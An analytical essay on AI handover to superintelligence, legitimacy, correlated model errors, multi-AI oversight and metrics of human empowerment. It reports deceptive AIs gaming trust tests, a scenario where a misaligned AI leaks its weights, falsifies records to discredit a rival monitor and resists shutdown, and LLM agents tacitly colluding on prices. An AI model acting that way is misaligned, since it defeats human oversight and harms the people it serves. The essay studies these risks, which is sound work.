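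In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the system would ever begin. *AI 2040* expects China to agree because China shares American fears and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. Friedman replies that the Communist Party also sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security and wants AI to strengthen the state. Even a successful agreement could therefore help the Party concentrate power at home, which is a serious problem for a plan meant to prevent tyranny.

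The plan could also weaken people's bargaining position before the handover. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, note that in the scenario only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone would receive a dividend, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But by the time voters had to decide whether to trust the AIs, the voters would be rich and almost entirely dependent on the AIs. AI forecasters are meant to help voters and politicians choose well. This would give people better advice, but it would come from the technology whose powers they are voting on.

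### Trust, consent and changing one's mind

The case for handing control to an AI depends on knowing that it is trustworthy, and an untrustworthy AI has a strong reason to appear trustworthy until it is in charge. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that an AI can be trusted. They give it a test that a trustworthy AI always passes and an untrustworthy one passes 10% of the time. If it passes, they should raise their estimate to about 91%. But a cleverer AI may recognise the test, and if an untrustworthy AI would pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise the estimate only to about 53%. Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence as AIs become better at deception, which is also when misplaced trust would do the most harm.

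Plan A proposes testing AIs while people can still contain them, then using their work to find something better than behavioural tests. Alexander hopes that researchers will eventually replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI, and prove that it is aligned or at least that it accepts correction. If trustworthiness had to be proved, an AI could not pass just by acting well. But somebody would first have to define it precisely enough for mathematics, and a proof that an AI met the wrong definition would be worth little. The author who replied to readers also admits that making AIs good enough at philosophy for a handover "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

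Even a trustworthy AI would need some right to rule. In Plan A, the United States and China negotiate the agreement, and Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". India, which has more people than either, would be one of these observers. Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections in which to reject the plan. Supporters can fairly reply that the present race to superintelligence has even less consent behind it, but voters can still elect governments that change course on AI, and they might lose that power after a handover.

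It would matter less who agreed to a handover if people could later cancel it. Rodriguez and Cox describe "keeping the whole thing reversible" as one of the aims of the decade before superintelligence, but that is much harder once AIs control the missiles. If a president could take back control by signing an order, one planning a coup could do the same, and the AI would no longer protect anybody. But if nobody could take it back, a mistake about the AI's values would be permanent. A compromise would be to let people reverse the handover only by large majorities in several countries, perhaps in two votes some years apart. This would work only if the AI obeyed a vote to remove it even when it was sure the voters were wrong, so people would still have to rely on an AI they had begun to distrust.

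### One will for people who disagree

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou argues against giving control even to a very good AI. Zhou claims that perfect alignment is impossible because there is no single human will for an AI to align with. Some AI researchers have hoped that an AI could follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou answers that even one person has conflicting desires, and that the conflict is often productive. Zhou also argues that no settlement between people could let everybody win, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", who would be right to resist.

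Two groups might claim the same holy site, each believing that sharing it would be sacrilege. A wise AI might find a compromise that nobody had thought of, but if none exists, it would have to choose a side or leave both dissatisfied. Human governments face the same problem, so the existence of losers does not by itself show that AI rule would be worse. Zhou adds the problem of permanence. People who lose an election can persuade others and win the next one, but those who lose under an AI that cannot be challenged might never get another chance.

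This objection is strong against asking a godlike AI to arrange the world, but weaker against a guardian that only prevents nuclear war, since people can agree to forbid something while disagreeing about almost everything else. But guardians also have to interpret their instructions. Turkey's generals, for example, believed they were protecting the republic when they overthrew its elected leaders. If a president declares an emergency and a court calls it unlawful, an AI told to prevent coups has to decide which of them is attempting one.

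Zhou's other reason is that he thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can improve themselves. He writes "I do not consent" to one in which machines solve all their problems for them. Somebody who regards government as a service, and judges it by its results, will find this puzzling. Evidence about how well AIs govern would not change Zhou's mind, because his objection does not depend on how well or fairly they would rule.

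### Whether there is another plan

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or so unstable that it would fall apart. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, have no better solution, and speak vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will think of one.

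Mowshowitz's example is a proposal by Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control. Barak suggests using aligned AIs to monitor other AIs, and keeping the aligned ones far enough ahead that no misaligned AI becomes capable of endangering the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type, but points out that the proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce. Such a cap would have to resist the pressure described in a post on X that Mowshowitz quotes. In it, an OpenAI employee known as roon says that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up giving more of themselves over to AI because those that do so succeed.

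Mowshowitz's argument leaves people with a choice between handing over control, relying on an arrangement that may collapse, and not building superintelligence. It does not show that handover is good, and opponents of handover can choose not to build superintelligence. They would then need a way to enforce the ban, and would face problems such as hidden chips and treaties that break down, which are why Plan A sets a deadline.

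The disagreement is partly about how long governments could hold back AI. People could put off the decision if the delay lasted a century, but if it lasted only ten or fifteen years, somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and a careful handover might be better than a careless one. The AI Futures Project also discusses Plan S, a longer delay that one reader describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Although the team has worked out a handover in detail, one member replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

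### The dispute over Anthropic

In late November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over the question. Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also mentioned an old product-vision slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

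Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

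Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accepted that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to job losses.

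Executives at rival companies had been arguing for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Everyone involved had a commercial interest in looking responsible, and Anthropic had gone public a week earlier. Castro observes that the executives' stated positions differ less than their rhetoric suggests, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

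Amodei's denial did not convince everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios told Castro that it stood by its report. Williams argued that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Parekh, for instance, lists Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, among those who expect a "handoff". Williams, a committed opponent of handover, had already argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had close links to AI companies and was too willing to give the future to AI. Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but he found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he could find was a 2023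 company slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval.

The two sides are partly discussing different people. Amodei's denial is good evidence of his stated position, but it does not show what his employees believe. Nor can readers infer what he secretly wants from his employees' beliefs. Williams's case would be stronger if it rested on company decisions, such as how Anthropic trains its models or whom it allows to overrule them.

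Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear when the task involves a car or a drug, but less clear when it is to allocate a country's resources or command its weapons, because those are a large part of governing. The distinction is also hard to apply to AI research. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. Writing code is a task, but an AI that also chose the experiments and designed its successor would make decisions that affect everyone, even if nobody had voted to let it govern. Amodei partly accepts this point, writing that AI development may need limits if AIs build later models too autonomously, because their abilities could then grow faster than people can control them.

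## Whether many AI systems behave as many

Several of the plans above depend on AIs checking one another. In Plan A, AIs from rival companies report suspicious behaviour to people, and Barak wants aligned AIs to monitor the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world of many superintelligences for a related reason. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI became dominant, there would be only a 10% chance that it shared those values. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would share them, and they think that minority might be enough to protect people.

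Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If all ten developers use the same training method, and it either works or fails for everyone, the chance is still 10%.

### The frontier in late 2026

Few organisations can afford to build the most capable AI. In *All Watched Over*, an essay for Windows on Theory, Barak compares today's systems with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Hobbyists weakened IBM's dominance of computing because computers became small and cheap, but AI has so far improved mainly by becoming bigger.

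The research group Epoch AI estimates how much *compute*, or computing capacity, five of the leading developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Compute used | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
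| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may actually have been first, but no firm was close to a monopoly. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result here is about 4.5, so compute was slightly more concentrated than if five firms had equal shares.

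The developers are less separate than they appear in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A failure at one cloud provider, or a government order to it, could therefore interrupt several rival AIs at once.

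Use is harder to measure than hardware. OpenAI serves around a billion people, but open-weight models are becoming serious competitors for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is growing, but they give little sign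 that it is about to close.

Government testers reached similar results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. GLM-5.2's cyber skills were closer to the frontier, matching those of an Anthropic model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same match on narrow cyber tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. All these comparisons use released models, so they understate the lead of any company that keeps its best model to itself.

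Counting open models greatly exaggerates how many different AIs there are. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news story about a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the site has over 3 million public models. More than 170,000 of them descend from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A flaw in an early Qwen model could survive in thousands of the others.

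*Distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, also makes models from different companies more alike. It is usually much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. Axios reported in June 2026 that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation" of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suspicion is not proof, and GLM's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios.

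If distillation is common, it helps followers keep up but may also pass on the leaders' mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A crackdown would leave fewer developers near the frontier, but those that remained would have learned more for themselves.

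### How a shared cause defeats five safeguards

Suppose that five AI safeguards each fail to stop 10% of dangerous acts. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a trick that gets past all five. The common cause occurs in 5% of cases, so all five fail together about once in 20. That is about 5,000 times as often as before, even though each safeguard is as reliable as it was.

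More generally, if each of n safeguards fails with probability p, and a share c of its failures comes from a cause common to all of them, the chance that they all fail is roughly

P = cp + [(1 − c)p]^n.

Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term. Ten safeguards with the same common cause would still all fail about once in 20 cases. If the common share fell from a half to a tenth, just five safeguards would fail together only once in 100 cases. Even if only 1% of each safeguard's failures were shared, all five would still fail together about once in 1,000 cases, a hundred times more often than if they were independent.

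So anyone who relies on several AIs to catch a dangerous act needs to know how often they make the same mistakes.

### Different companies, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the study took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they had picked the same wrong answer.

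On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this remains true as AI improves, the most powerful systems will be among the least independent.

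Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. This is a bad sign for plans to have one AI inspect another's work.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 employers, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' preferences had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all the rejections were mistakes, but applying to more employers helped them much less than it should have.

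Some wrong answers tempt everybody, so people would also agree on wrong answers more often than random guessers. Comparing AIs with chance therefore makes them look unusually alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The true difference may be smaller, because the people answered different questions and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

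Some models do seem to differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks and found a group of models from different companies whose errors had an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, but they were also the two best performers, and models that make few errors have few to share. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The similarity between two companies' models can therefore vary widely by task, so a safety case that relies on two models being different would have to test them on the job they will do.

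Models also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. Repetitive metaphors are harmless, but someone who consults several AIs about a new problem may get the same few suggestions from all of them and believe they have heard every option.

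### What a mixed team can do

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, by the philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo, is more hopeful. They argue that diverse teams of AIs should make discoveries that no single model would, because models get stuck in different places and one can continue where another stops. Diversity also stops a group from settling on an answer too early. For decades most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking and eventually showed that bacteria were to blame. If the profession had been more uniform, perhaps nobody would have kept looking.

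Singer and Garzino Demo apply a strict standard for deep diversity. They expect separate errors mainly from models with different training data or different basic designs. Copies of one model can produce new ideas if they are run with more randomness, or if one is told to think like an economist and another like a political theorist. But if the model's training left out an important chemical reaction, all of them will probably miss it. Today's leading developers mostly use similar designs and compete on the same benchmarks, so the market does not reliably supply the variety that the argument depends on.

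Mixed teams of existing models help somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments in which several AIs write the same program and the majority decides the result. In one, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) may help with that choice. It uses compression software to estimate how differently two models generate text, and finds that pairs that differ more tend to fail together less often. The relationship is weak, and it showed up less reliably with two of the four compression programs.

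A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

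The value of a mixed team therefore depends on whether anybody can recognise a right answer. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, one success in 15 attempts is enough, so variety is very useful. If nobody can check the answer, people have to trust the majority or the model with the best record. Oversight of AI involves both situations. If one AI points to a hidden flaw in a rival's code and 14 others disagree, engineers can inspect the code to see whether it is right. A warning that a rival has bad intentions, without evidence they can check, is much easier to ignore.

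Even models with no blind spots in common can make the same mistake if people give them the same faulty instructions. If a hospital's specification for a drug pump omits a maximum dose, five excellent AIs may each build a pump with no dose limit.

### Rivals that cooperate against their customers

Many AIs can behave as one by making the same mistakes. They may also do so by learning to cooperate at someone else's expense, even when their interests conflict.

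Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to each other, and their instructions told them to maximize long-run profit without mentioning collusion. They soon charged more than competitive firms would. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor would usually increase sales.

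Two patient sellers can keep prices high without a secret agreement, or any communication at all, if both understand that a price cut would lose them money over time. Suppose that two shops each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $60 when both charge a low one. A shop that cuts its price earns $150 on the first day, but its rival then matches the cut and both earn $60 a day from then on. Compared with keeping its price high, the first shop gains $50 once and loses $40 every day afterwards, so it is worse off by the third day.

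Real markets have more sellers, new entrants and less predictable customers, all of which make this harder. But customers in the experiment paid more even though the agents belonged to different firms and had different goals, which is a clear warning against assuming that competition between AIs will protect people.

### A bargain over people's heads

Much more capable AIs might make much larger bargains. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which three American companies are within a month of each other in the AI race and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. The leading American AI, Agent-4, secretly has goals of its own. It expects its developer to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent asks its own AI, Deep-1, to study the copy. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the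 two AIs merge their operations so thoroughly that neither can easily betray the other.

Meanwhile, the US government orders Agent-4 and a rival American AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts doubt on Elara-3. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, and it responds by publishing its own weights and offering its services to dozens of governments.

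After threats of war and an attack on a data centre, the AIs negotiate. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The AIs then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms control treaty and this private deal. Only the most senior US officials know about the deal. Other governments accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is. A single AI is then in charge of enforcing the rules in a world of several competing AIs, and most of humanity has had no say in the terms.

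The story is an illustration, not evidence that any of this will happen. Its author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds the pace a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's simulation exercises.

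The reasoning about trust is more useful than the plot. Each AI would prefer to cooperate only as long as it has to and then seize everything, so a deal needs some way to prevent betrayal. At first the AIs rely on their need for each other, then on inspections, and finally on an enforcer they build together. People could be left out at the last step because they can't inspect the enforcer as well as the AIs can. Better tools for understanding AI would therefore make it harder for AIs to bargain without people's knowledge.

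Having several developers also helps people in the story. One of the three American companies keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its competitors do, and it produces the aligned AI, Elara-3. Without Elara-3, nobody in the negotiations would have represented humans. The author concludes that more developers make both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely, and is unsure which effect matters more. Aligned AIs would have the truth and human support on their side, while misaligned ones could break the law and attack wherever defence was weakest.

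### Whether one would pull ahead anyway

All this assumes that several AIs stay roughly equal. A three-month lead might not matter much today, but it could become decisive if AIs began to improve themselves quickly, because the danger of a lead depends on how long it is relative to the time AIs take to double in capability. Suppose that the leader is three months ahead and that every developer's AI doubles in capability at the same regular interval. If the interval is a year, the leader is always about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it is a month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it is a week, about 8,000 times.

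The doubling time may stay long enough for rivals to remain in contention because, although better AIs can think of improvements quickly, building chips and power stations takes months or years. If training each new model also takes several months, a rival three months behind is at most about one generation behind. But an AI that could improve itself without a new training run would avoid some of this delay, and a leader might also use its advantage to hack into rivals' training runs and slow them down.

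Rivals can also join forces against whoever is winning, as Europe's monarchies often did. Epoch AI estimates that the other four developers together had about two and a half times as much compute as OpenAI. An alliance would have to form before the leader was too far ahead to catch, and its members would have to know how large the lead was, which is difficult if companies keep their best models secret.

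A government could end the competition much faster than any AI could. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, while Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. In the scenario, the president uses emergency powers to transfer most of the leading company's compute to a competitor, and a committee of officials and executives takes over important decisions. If the US government did the same with the real companies, all their AIs would have one controller, even though they might still make different mistakes.

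## How human agency could be measured

Researchers have no accepted measure of human agency, meaning how much say people have over what happens, though they can count a company's chips and calculate how often two models make the same mistake. Anyone who claims that concentrated AI raises or lowers human agency therefore has to explain what they would measure, ideally before looking at any results. Otherwise an optimist can find confirmation in everything people can now do with AI, and a pessimist can find it in every decision people no longer make.

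A good measure of human agency would fall when people's choices stopped making a difference, even if they were happy, but not merely because someone delegated a chore they could take back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes similar research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds past which that influence is critically weakened, and testing which remedies work. The paper adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

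### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that would apply to a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person. It observed that sugar is useful to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each gives its owner more options. Counting the available actions is not enough to measure those options, because several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions.

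They therefore treated an action as a message that someone sends to the future. *Empowerment* is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world, as far as the person can perceive them:

E = max I(A; S).

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is what the person perceives some number of steps later, and I is the *mutual information* between A and S, the average number of bits someone learns about A by seeing only S. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing between the actions, because empowerment concerns what people could do rather than what they do.

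Suppose a person has four possible actions, and each leads to a different future. Anyone who sees the future can work out which action the person took, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an AI produces the same pleasant future whatever the person does, no one can work out the action from the future, and empowerment is 0 bits. If two rival AIs fight over the outcome and ignore the person, the future is hard to predict but still doesn't depend on the person's action, so empowerment is again 0.

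Partial influence gives a score in between. If an AI follows the person's choice half the time and otherwise picks one of the four futures at random, the person gets their choice 62.5% of the time, but their empowerment is only about 0.45 bits.

| World | AIs | Is life pleasant? | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI carries out whichever of four plans the person picks | 1 | Depends on the choice | 2 bits |
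| An AI provides the same pleasant future regardless | 1 | Yes | 0 bits |
| Rival AIs fight over the outcome and ignore the person | 2 | Depends on who wins | 0 bits |
| Rival AIs compete for the person's custom, and either will carry out any of the four plans | 2 | Depends on the choice | 2 bits |

Welfare, the number of systems and agency are therefore three separate things, and a researcher has to measure each of them.

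The score also depends on how far ahead one looks. An AI might let people choose freely for ten years while ensuring that every choice leads to the same world after fifty. Their empowerment would be high over ten years and zero over fifty. The score depends on what people notice too, because Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore effects that someone never perceives, such as making a particular neuron fire. This approach works less well for voters than for robots, because voters may influence a treaty they never hear about.

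Nobody can list all the actions open to a real person, or all the futures they might lead to, so researchers approximate empowerment in narrow tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only text that a language model can easily predict, on the reasoning that predictable text involves little real choice. The programmer still makes the important design decisions, so this kind of delegation should reduce human agency very little.

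### Options nobody values

Klyubin and colleagues accept that empowerment would count a creature's ability to make a flash of light in the dark, whether or not the flash was useful. This is a serious flaw in a measure of human agency. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three turns in which to act. In one version, an AI blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, on each turn. The person can achieve nothing they want, but there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, so the score is 9 bits. In the other version, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the goals on any turn. There are only 13 possible histories, including the one in which the person never acts, so the score is 3.7 bits.

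An AI that maximised empowerment would choose the switches. A government could exploit the same flaw by offering citizens thousands of ways to customise their homes but no way to change a law.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that a company could run on records of how people use its AI. It compares p, how often people get what they are trying to get, with q, how often they would get it by chance. The outcomes must then carry at least

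p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits of information about people's goals. Suppose users have four equally common goals, each outcome satisfies exactly one of them, and users succeed 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The formula gives about 1.37 bits. Now suppose the AI gives everybody the same outcome, and it happens to satisfy all four goals. Users always succeed, but they would also always succeed by chance, so the formula gives 0. The check can therefore tell a responsive AI from one that is merely generous. It needs accurate records of what people were trying to do, and researchers must also confirm that p is above q, because an AI that reliably frustrated its users would produce a positive number as well.

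### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the problem of useless switches by counting goals that people might have. For each possible goal, they estimate the chance p that a person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂(sum of p² over all the goals).

Someone who could certainly achieve any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. Squaring p gives more weight to reliable outcomes. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses is worth log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because it offers a half chance at each of four outcomes and the squares sum to 4 × ¼ = 1.

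Because the estimate of p allows for human error, adding options can reduce a person's power. Suppose a person picks the option they want 95% of the time when there are two. In Heitzig and Potham's model of error, the same person would pick correctly about 53% of the time from 18 options and 2% of the time from 1,000. Their power would peak at about 2.3 bits with 18 options and fall below zero with 1,000.

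This preference for reliability affects comparisons between one AI and several. If a single AI fixes which of four futures will happen, the person has 0 bits. If rival AIs fight and each future is equally likely, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = ¼, and the person has −2 bits, even though the person has no influence in either case. One can defend the difference because people find it easier to plan in a predictable world, but it gives a single dominant AI an advantage unrelated to anyone's choices. Using p instead of p² would remove the advantage, and a study comparing the two worlds should report both versions.

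Scores also depend on which goals the researchers list. Listing a thousand French towns separately would make the freedom to settle in any of them worth almost 10 bits, while listing France once would make that freedom worth very little. Researchers would have to fix the list before the study and use the same one for every world they compared.

### How the measure treats inequality

Adding up everyone's bits could hide a dictatorship. Ten people with 2 bits each have 20 bits in total, but so do a ruler with 20 bits and nine subjects with none. Heitzig and Potham instead give each person a penalty of 2^(−W), where W is the person's number of bits. The penalty is 1 for somebody with no bits, a half for 1 bit, a quarter for 2 bits, and almost nothing for the ruler. The total is 2.5 for the ten equals and about 9 for the dictatorship. A lower total is better, so equality scores much better than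 dictatorship.

It also protects a person's last choice from being traded for one other person's gain. If two people have 1 bit each, their penalties add up to 1. Taking away one person's only choice raises that person's penalty to 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. But this protection can fail when two other people gain. If three people have 1 bit each, their total penalty is 1.5. Taking away one person's choice to give the others 3 bits each reduces the total to 1.25.

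Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, strengthen the protection by changing the penalty to 2^(−ξW), where a larger ξ means greater aversion to inequality. Protecting one person's last choice against gains by k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1). For 8 billion others, that is about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. They admit that such strong aversion may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everybody has some minimal rights.

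An AI can also make power less equal without anyone intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one simulated person, the user, in a small grid while a bystander moved around nearby. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Across 400 layouts and several kinds of assistant, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of cases. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander. The figure was 96% when it tried to infer the user's goal and 27% when it tried to increase the user's empowerment.

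The experiment used 5-by-5 grids, so its percentages are weak evidence about real life. The comparison with a reference case is more useful, because it separates the AI's effect from what the surroundings would have caused anyway. The experiment also gives a reason to measure the agency of everyone an AI affects, not only its users.

### Choices that somebody else has shaped

A person may have many options today only because an AI allows it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, therefore defines power by what people can guarantee for themselves whatever the AI does. For a given set of preferences, the measure is how good a result the person's best plan would achieve against the most harmful AI behaviour possible. This follows the republican idea of freedom as *non-domination*, or not living at another's mercy. By this standard, the subjects of a benevolent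 dictator have little power even if the dictator never refuses them. Similarly, an AI that grants any of four wishes but could stop at any time gives people 2 bits of empowerment but guarantees them nothing.

Worst-case guarantees do not always produce a ranking. Oberman gives the example of a rich person who is housebound and a poor person who is mobile. Each can secure things the other cannot, so deciding who has more power means deciding how much each thing matters.

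A harder problem is that an AI can change what people want. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) discusses *nudges*, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Nobody loses an option, but more people end up in the plan. Any measure that counts options would show no loss of agency, even if an AI nudged how millions of people vote. Oberman's measure also leaves out changes in what people want. Koralus notes that some researchers find no evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' preference for positive results, so the effect may be smaller than governments hoped. But Koralus worries about AI that frames many of a person's choices at once.

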